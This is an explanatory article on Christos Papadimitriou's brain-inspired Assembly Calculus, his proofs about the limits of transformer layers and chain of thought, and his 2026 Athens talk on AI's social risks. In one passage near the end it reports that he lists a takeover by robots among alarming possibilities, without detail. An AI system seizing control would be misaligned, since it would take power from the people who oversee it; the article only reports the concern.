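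In each area, only the $k$ neurons with the most input fire next, where $k$ is about 1,000. This rule models the effect of the inhibitory neurons that limit activity in a real brain. When neuron $j$ fires and neuron $i$ fires one step later, the synapse from $j$ to $i$ strengthens by a factor of $1+\beta$, with $\beta = 0.05$.

Suppose 1,000 neurons representing the sight of a dog fire repeatedly into a second area. A neuron there receives $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$ synapses from them on average, but some receive more by chance. The 1,000 neurons that fire in the second area are the top 0.1%, with about 21 synapses or more.

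At the next step, those 1,000 neurons also send input to the rest of their area. Some neurons that narrowly missed being in the first group now receive more input than some of its members, and replace them. Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues (2020), in *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons*, calculate that the second group shares roughly half its members with the first, for a broad range of parameters.

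The group's membership would keep shifting if synapses never changed, but neurons that fire repeatedly gain an advantage because their synapses strengthen. Ten strengthenings multiply a weight by $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$, so 21 strengthened synapses count for as much as 34 unstrengthened ones. The chance that even one of the million neurons has 34 synapses from the stimulus is well under 1%. Synapses within the group strengthen too, and before long other neurons stop displacing its members, making the group an assembly.

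From then on, the stimulus reliably activates the assembly, and activating part of the assembly can also activate the rest. In simulations, firing 40% of the neurons in a well-reinforced assembly activated nearly all the others, much as a fragment can bring back a whole memory.

An area of this size has about ten billion synapses. The simulator creates them only as needed, which cuts the work about a thousandfold and lets the model run on a laptop.

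### The Assembly Calculus

The 2020 paper turned such behaviour into the instructions of a programming language, the Assembly Calculus. "Project" creates a copy of an assembly in another area, as in the dog example. "Associate" makes two assemblies overlap more after they have fired together. This could explain why, in one experiment, a neuron that responded to a familiar place, such as the Pyramids, began to respond to a familiar person after the subject saw a picture of that person there. "Merge" links two assemblies to a new one in a third area, and the new assembly could represent a two-word phrase.

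Papadimitriou and his colleagues proved that projection converges quickly to a stable assembly with high probability if synapses strengthen fast enough. The probability is over the random wiring, so projection could still fail in a few brains. In *Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons* (2019), Papadimitriou and Vempala had already proved convergence when the strengthening is fairly weak.

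The 2020 paper also shows that, under suitable assumptions, the calculus can perform any computation that needs about $n/k$ bits of memory. Under much weaker assumptions, it can perform any that needs about $\sqrt{n/k}$ bits. With the values above, these are on the order of 1,000 bits and 30 bits.

This second result depends on extra instructions, such as detecting which assembly has just fired or switching an area on and off. Papadimitriou and colleagues added these to make the system programmable, and they concede that the additions lack the biological justification of the other operations. It was also unclear where a brain would store such programs. In *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ*, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2023) replaced the programs with long-range inhibitory neurons, which are found in real brains and can silence a whole area.

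They also admit that it is "definitely unrealistic" for all neurons to fire in step, but cite simulations where neurons don't fire in step and assemblies behave much the same way. In his lecture slides *Language, Computation, and the Brain* (2021), Papadimitriou calls the model "quite realistic" by the standards of formal models of the brain.

### A parser made of neurons

Papadimitriou chose language as the main test because he considers it the hardest thing any brain has done. In *A Biologically Plausible Parser* (2021), Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou simulated a system that works out the grammatical structure of English sentences. One area, the lexicon, contained a ready-made assembly for every word. Other areas stood for grammatical roles such as subject, verb and object. Each word came with instructions for opening and closing the routes between areas.

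In the sentence "cats chase dogs", the route from the lexicon to the subject area is open at the start, so "cats" forms an assembly there. "Chase" opens the verb area, where a new assembly forms with links to the subject, and then opens the object area for "dogs". The strengthened synapses record which words belong together.

The parser found the right structure for all 200 test sentences, which the researchers had built by hand from ten patterns and 100 words. At a realistic firing rate it would take 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per word, roughly as fast as people process language. It could also detect some errors. In "the dogs lived cats", "lived" takes no object, so the object area stays closed and the parser cannot place "cats".

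The parser's basic design failed on "the big bad problem" because "bad" overwrote "big". Adding areas fixed this, but clauses in the middle of a sentence, as in "cats, when they are fearless, chase dogs", were harder. In *Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (2022), Mitropolsky, Papadimitriou, Yannakakis and two colleagues extended the parser to such sentences. The extended parser processes the inner clause first, then returns to the earlier words and skips the part already done.

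The parser shows that simulated neurons can apply a grammar, but not how they could acquire one. The researchers wrote the instructions attached to the words, and those instructions amount to the grammar.

### Learning words and word order

The 2023 system learned nouns and verbs from two-word sentences, and the 2025 version added word order. Its lexicon starts blank and has two areas, one with stronger connections to a visual area and the other with stronger connections to a motor area. Each training sentence is grounded, meaning it comes with the scene it describes. The sight of a dog and the action of jumping both stay active throughout "dog jumps", so the system can't determine from a single sentence which word is the noun.

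Repetition separates nouns from verbs. The word "dog" always comes with the sight of a dog, while the actions vary. In the lexical area tied to vision, mostly the same neurons therefore fire each time, and they form an assembly. In the other area, the input keeps changing, and so do the neurons that respond. After "dog" had occurred with seven different verbs, the response to it was fully stable in the first area and only about 30% stable in the second. Verbs show the reverse pattern, so the first area becomes a noun area and the second a verb area.

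This took about ten sentences per word, and the total grew in proportion to the vocabulary. These runs used smaller areas than usual, with 100,000 neurons, $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.06$. The method worked whether the subject came before the verb, as in English, or after it, as in Irish.

The system needed further training to learn word order. Three areas represent who acts, what the action is and who is acted on, and only one of them can fire at a time. In an English sentence, neurons in a separate subject area are still firing when the verb arrives. This strengthens their synapses to the action area, so the system records that the verb follows the subject.

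To produce a sentence, the simulation presents a scene and a grammatical mood, such as statement or question. The mood activates the area for the first word. A trigger then silences all three areas for one step, and the area with the strongest learned input fires next. The system could correctly order sentences that Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou had withheld from training, and could learn different word orders for different moods.

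It learned all six possible orders of subject, verb and object, but needed many more sentences for the two that begin with the object. It could not learn those two, or verb-object-subject, unless at least half of the training sentences had objects. These three orders are also the rarest among the world's languages. The match is suggestive, but the rarity was known beforehand and has other possible explanations, such as a general tendency to mention the actor first.

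The system also starts with a lot of help. The researchers supply an assembly for the sound of each word, others for each object and action, and the information about who did what to whom. Its words all name things one can see or do. It ignores words like "the" and has no adjectives or adverbs, so it produces a sentence by putting two or three words in order. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou expect simple extensions to fill many of these gaps, but they say abstract words such as "bravery" will need a new kind of representation.

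They see the result as evidence that ordinary mammalian neurons are enough for language, without a special gene or type of cell. At most, it shows that such neurons could be enough for the simple tasks in the simulation, given the right areas and connections. It doesn't explain why only humans have language.

### Is this how brains work?

NEMO learns differently from today's AI systems. The standard way of training neural networks, backpropagation, measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how each connection should change to reduce it. In NEMO, a synapse changes based only on the firing of the two neurons it joins. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou consider this an advantage of their model, because nobody has observed backpropagation in an animal brain. Some neuroscientists suspect that brains approximate backpropagation in another way, so the difference may be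 smaller than it looks.

Local learning also has a drawback, since it does not directly optimize the system's performance on a task. Adelson, Sethu and Dang (2026) encountered this problem in *Beyond Deep Learning* when they applied the Assembly Calculus to recorded speech, which the language experiments had bypassed. They gave each category its own area and added a rule that weakens unused synapses. Their system identified 47.5% of speech sounds from 39 categories, where guessing would get 2.6%, and 45.1% of spoken commands from a list of ten. It used little training data but was less accurate than established deep learning systems.

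Papadimitriou's claims about real brains have varied. In the slides for his talk *how does the brain make language?*, he describes such systems as "a proof of existence, not a hypothesis" about how the brain does it, and warns that however clever you are, "you could be doing the wrong thing". The 2025 paper goes further, presenting the design as a concrete hypothesis about the human language system that could predict which areas become active when people understand or produce sentences.

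In 2020 his team received a grant to test its predictions about language with brain scans, working with neuropsychologists at the City University of New York. The 2025 paper's evidence about the brain comes from other groups. In one of their experiments, which fits the model well, different parts of the brain responded to "truck" in "the ball hit the truck" and "the truck hit the ball". The part that responded in the first sentence also responded in "the truck was hit by the ball", so it seemed to track the truck's role and not its position. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain has areas dedicated to grammar, and Mitropolsky and colleagues avoid taking sides by saying that the areas in their model might have other functions too.

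## What has he proved about language models, and what does he say about AI?

Papadimitriou's simulated parser had trouble with clauses inside clauses, and around the same time these seemed to be a problem for transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. Theorists represent this kind of grammar with brackets. In "the dog that the cats chase barks", the pair "cats" and "chase" sits inside the pair "dog" and "barks", just as the square brackets sit inside the round ones in ([]). Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, transformers cannot handle brackets nested without limit.

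In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), Yao, Peng and colleagues, including Papadimitriou, proved that a transformer can handle brackets nested to any fixed depth. People rarely nest clauses more than three deep, so the team offered this as a simpler explanation for transformers' success on real text than the possibility that linguists had overestimated the importance of nesting in human language.

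A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention computes a weighted average of information from the other tokens, with weights based on how well each pair of tokens matches. The results go on to the next layer.

The paper describes two ways to process brackets. In the first, each layer compares every bracket with its nearest unmatched neighbour and cancels the two if they form a pair. Given ([]), the first layer cancels the square brackets and the second cancels the round ones. Given ([)], the first layer finds a square bracket facing a round one and marks an error. Brackets nested $D$ deep take $D+1$ layers. This design assumes that each token copies from a single other token, which real language models don't do. The second design uses ordinary averaging and needs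 only two layers, whatever the depth. The first layer calculates each bracket's depth, and the second uses the depths to find the most recent bracket still open, which the next closing bracket must match.

In experiments, trained transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on inputs much longer than those in their training, but only when the researchers labelled each token with its position divided by the length of the text. Two standard ways of labelling positions failed on longer inputs. (The paper also cites work on language models by Isabel Papadimitriou, a different researcher.)

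### Faye, Grace and Xavier

A few years later, while a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind in Zurich, Papadimitriou was looking for things that transformers cannot do. He worked with Binghui Peng, who had also worked on the bracket paper, and Srini Narayanan of Google. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024), they looked for a root cause of hallucinations, which are answers that conflict with a model's training data or its prompt.

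In one of their examples, a language model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, even though the prompt included the father's name, Nicolas Chopin, and Nicolas Chopin's date of birth. The question calls for function composition, which means applying one function ("birthday of") to the result of another ("father of").

Their main tool is communication complexity, which measures how many bits people must exchange to work something out when each has only part of the information but can do unlimited calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a calendar of $n$ days and want to know whether they share a free day. In the worst case they must exchange about $n$ bits, roughly as many as it would take for one of them to read out a whole calendar.

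The proof about transformers involves three people. Grace knows who everybody's mother is, Faye knows everybody's profession, and Xavier wants to know the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Even if Faye knows the question is about John, she doesn't know who his mother is, so she has to send Xavier her whole list of professions.

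With $n$ people and $n$ professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to specify one of them. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists must produce the same message. Those two lists give different professions for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.

A single attention layer faces the same difficulty. It computes its answer at the token "John", as a weighted average over the whole prompt, and this average splits into parts:

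$$y = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

Here $F$ is the contribution of the sentences about professions, $G$ that of the sentences about mothers, and $X$ that of the question. The terms in the denominator are the corresponding total weights. Faye could calculate $F$ and $F'$ herself and send them to Xavier. $F$ consists of $d$ numbers and $F'$ is one number, each with $p$ bits. The layer repeats the calculation in $H$ parallel "heads", so Faye's list can affect the answer only through $H(d+1)p$ bits. If that is less than $n \log_2 n$, the layer must get some questions wrong.

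Take 8 heads, 64 numbers per head, 16 bits per number and 1,024 people. The layer passes on at most $8 \times 65 \times 16 = 8{,}320$ bits about a list that takes $1{,}024 \times 10 = 10{,}240$ bits to describe. It falls short by 1,920 bits. Peng and colleagues prove that the error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions, is then at least

$$\frac{1{,}920}{3 \times 10{,}240} = 6.25\%.$$

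Faye and Xavier could come fairly close to this minimum. If she sent 832 professions in full and left out the other 192, he would be wrong at most 18.75% of the time. A real layer probably does worse, because it is limited to weighted averages and cannot encode the list cleverly.

The underlying problem is that a layer does all its lookups at once, so it would have to find the profession before Helen's name was available. Grace's part hardly matters, because the same argument applies to a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer must form at the last token, which does not yet contain Einstein's name.

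A second layer can remove the difficulty, since the first can find "Helen" and the second can find her profession. Real models have many large layers. The biggest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers, each with 96 heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the theorem would limit a single layer of that size only if there were more than about 14,000 people.

The paper nevertheless claims in its introduction to prove that large language models cannot compose functions reliably, but the theorem does not show this. The discussion at the end is more careful and says that the results about composition "break down for multiple layers".

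### More steps and more layers

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, also helps. Once a model has written "John's mother is Helen", it has only one fact left to look up. Peng and colleagues asked how many such steps a single layer needs for a long chain of lookups, such as finding somebody's mother's mother's mother.

For this they used pointer chasing, a problem that goes back to a 1982 paper by Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser. Alice and Bob each have a list whose entries point to entries in the other's, and they have to follow the pointers from a given start. If they take turns, each message needs only $\log_2 n$ bits. But if they have one round too few, or the wrong person must begin, they need exponentially more bits. A layer that solved long chains in a few written steps would let Alice and Bob solve the problem with fewer bits than it requires, so the layer needs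 at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ steps.

This is a weak limit in practice. The hard case in the proof is a chain of $\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ lookups. With the values above, a chain of ten lookups would need a list of about 8 billion entries. A person would also have to follow such a chain one step at a time, so it seems harsh to call this a defect of transformers.

The paper also shows that, for a transformer with any fixed number of layers, a computer can work out the next token using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, because it can recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. Some problems seem to need more memory, such as deciding from a list of direct flights whether a traveller can get from Athens to Lima with any number of changes.

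The class L contains the problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory. NL contains those it could solve with the same memory if it could make guesses that were always right. The flight problem is among the hardest in NL. If L and NL differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for arbitrarily long lists without writing out steps. For some harder tasks, such as calculating the output of a circuit, the same limit follows from the weaker assumption that L differs from P. Peng and colleagues suggest that these limits help explain why, in experiments by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, transformers got rapidly worse at multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps grew.

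As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly proved or refuted either assumption. Even if both are true, nobody knows how long a prompt must be before the difficulty appears. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings".

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) used no unproved assumptions in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They studied decoder-only transformers, the type behind the leading chatbots, in which a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The task is to apply a chain of $L$ functions. Each step after the first also needs information that appears only at the end of the prompt, so earlier tokens can't combine the functions in advance.

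They proved that $L$ layers cannot solve this task unless the size of the layers grows with some power of the prompt's length. With $L+1$ layers, each layer can be much smaller. A single small layer is also enough if it can write out $L$ steps. This was the first proof, without assuming any complexity conjectures, that chain of thought makes some task exponentially easier.

However, the theorem has no direct consequences for real models. It applies when $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. With two layers and the values used earlier, the prompt would need at least $8{,}192^{256}$ tokens, a number with about a thousand digits.

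Chen and colleagues also point to earlier proofs that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes out enough steps. Chain of thought can therefore also overcome the memory limit, though it may take a great many steps.

### Did real chatbots have this problem?

Peng and colleagues tried small puzzles on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard before 21 January 2024. In one, Jan was born a year after Nancy, and Nancy is seven years older than John. That makes Jan six years older than John. GPT-4 and Bard answered eight years, and GPT-3.5 answered eight days.

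These examples are now out of date, and they were never good evidence for the theorem. The puzzle involves three people, far too few for the limit on a single layer to matter, and the researchers had let the chatbots reason step by step, so the mistakes must have had some other cause.

In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) ran larger tests on models of the same generation. GPT-4 multiplied four-digit by three-digit numbers correctly only about 27% of the time. Jamba, which combines attention with a design called a state space model, was correct 17% of the time. Prompting techniques meant to improve reasoning did not solve the problem. The paper also adapts the argument about Faye, Grace and Xavier to state space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. A single layer of this kind has a similar limit, because everything it passes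 on about Faye's list must fit into a limited number of bits.

AI has since moved far beyond such arithmetic. In November 2026, Fortnow recalled on his and Gasarch's blog that four years earlier he had described machine learning as apparently unable to add many numbers or multiply large ones. By 2026, AI models were finding proofs. This doesn't contradict Papadimitriou's theorems, since a model can write out a proof step by step, but it shows that the theorems tell us little about what a model can do when it can write out intermediate steps.

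### The Athens speech

Papadimitriou set out his broader views on AI in a talk in Greek on 11 March 2026, speaking online from New York to an audience in Athens at the tenth-anniversary event of the think tank diaNEOsis. Archimedes, the institute he co-founded, summarized the talk in English in *Christos Papadimitriou Speaks on “Artificial Intelligence”*, and a press release by διαΝΕΟσις (2026) quotes some of his remarks in Greek.

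In the English version, he calls AI "one of the greatest inventions of all time". The Greek version has "discoveries", which fits better with his view that nobody fully understands AI. He described the period since 2012 as one of "sudden, unexpected, and unexplainable success", but offered four factors that may explain it. Computers had become fast enough, the internet supplied billions of texts and images, researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton had persisted, and backpropagation, which others had dismissed as old and tired, worked. These factors help explain why the success came when it did, but not why the models are so capable.

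He said that AI is not a science by Aristotle's definition, and that it remains an empirical phenomenon that resists scientific understanding. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, similarly describes theoretical understanding as "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering. It attributes this to the models' enormous size and to behaviour that smaller models do not show. Papadimitriou's own theorems are consistent with this judgement, since they identify tasks that certain transformers cannot do but do not explain the successes.

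He also reminded the audience that a language model can only guess one word after another. That fairly describes how it produces an answer, but it isn't much of a limit. Chen and colleagues cite results showing that a transformer producing one token after another can in principle carry out any efficient computation.

He made a stronger objection about grounding, saying that people connect words with experiences, while language models use statistics to connect them with tens of thousands of other words. His own brain model, NEMO, reflects this difference by learning each word together with the sight or action it describes.

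He considered AI regulation necessary but practically impossible, because giant companies and the superpowers were in a race that allowed no calm, democratic discussion. He saw no global effort comparable to those on nuclear power and climate change. Borrowing from the opening of Cavafy's poem *Walls*, he said that humanity was developing a highly dangerous technology "with no consideration, no pity, no shame". The poem's speaker discovers too late that others have walled him in.

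Papadimitriou worries about mass unemployment, and called AI "a mechanism that produces inequality". He also warned that a few states and companies could end up with too much power. He thinks no one can rule out artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that surpass people at everything, and he wants people to consider its consequences urgently. He listed a takeover by robots among the alarming possibilities, though the summary includes no estimate of how likely he thinks it is. He said data centres could make environmental problems worse by using huge amounts of energy and water, or AI could help by finding new materials and cutting pollution.

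The think tank invited him back for a second event on 27 May. The programme, διαΝΕΟσις's *ΑΙ & Ανθρώπινες Αξίες* (2026) ("AI and Human Values"), is subtitled "Can we control artificial intelligence?" and lists him as the keynote speaker, speaking on the history of AI and "our future".

### His forecast of a slowdown

In the March speech Papadimitriou predicted that AI would soon solve all the relatively easy problems, and that its growth would then slow down while the real problems remained. Seven months later there was no sign of a slowdown in his own field. AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI also proved the conjecture about rough equilibria that he had proposed with Babichenko and Rubinstein. Experts had failed for years to settle some of these questions, so they were not easy by human standards.

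Fortnow also mentions a computer-generated, formally checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Like Papadimitriou, he is a complexity theorist who underestimated AI. He admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine it finding such proofs within five years.

The forecast could still come true. It had no firm date, and mathematics may suit AI unusually well because computers can check proofs. But if "real problems" means whatever AI has not solved yet, no result could count against the forecast. Grounding is a more definite example, but the summary includes no test that would show whether a machine had achieved it. P versus NP would be a clearer test. Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes this problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.
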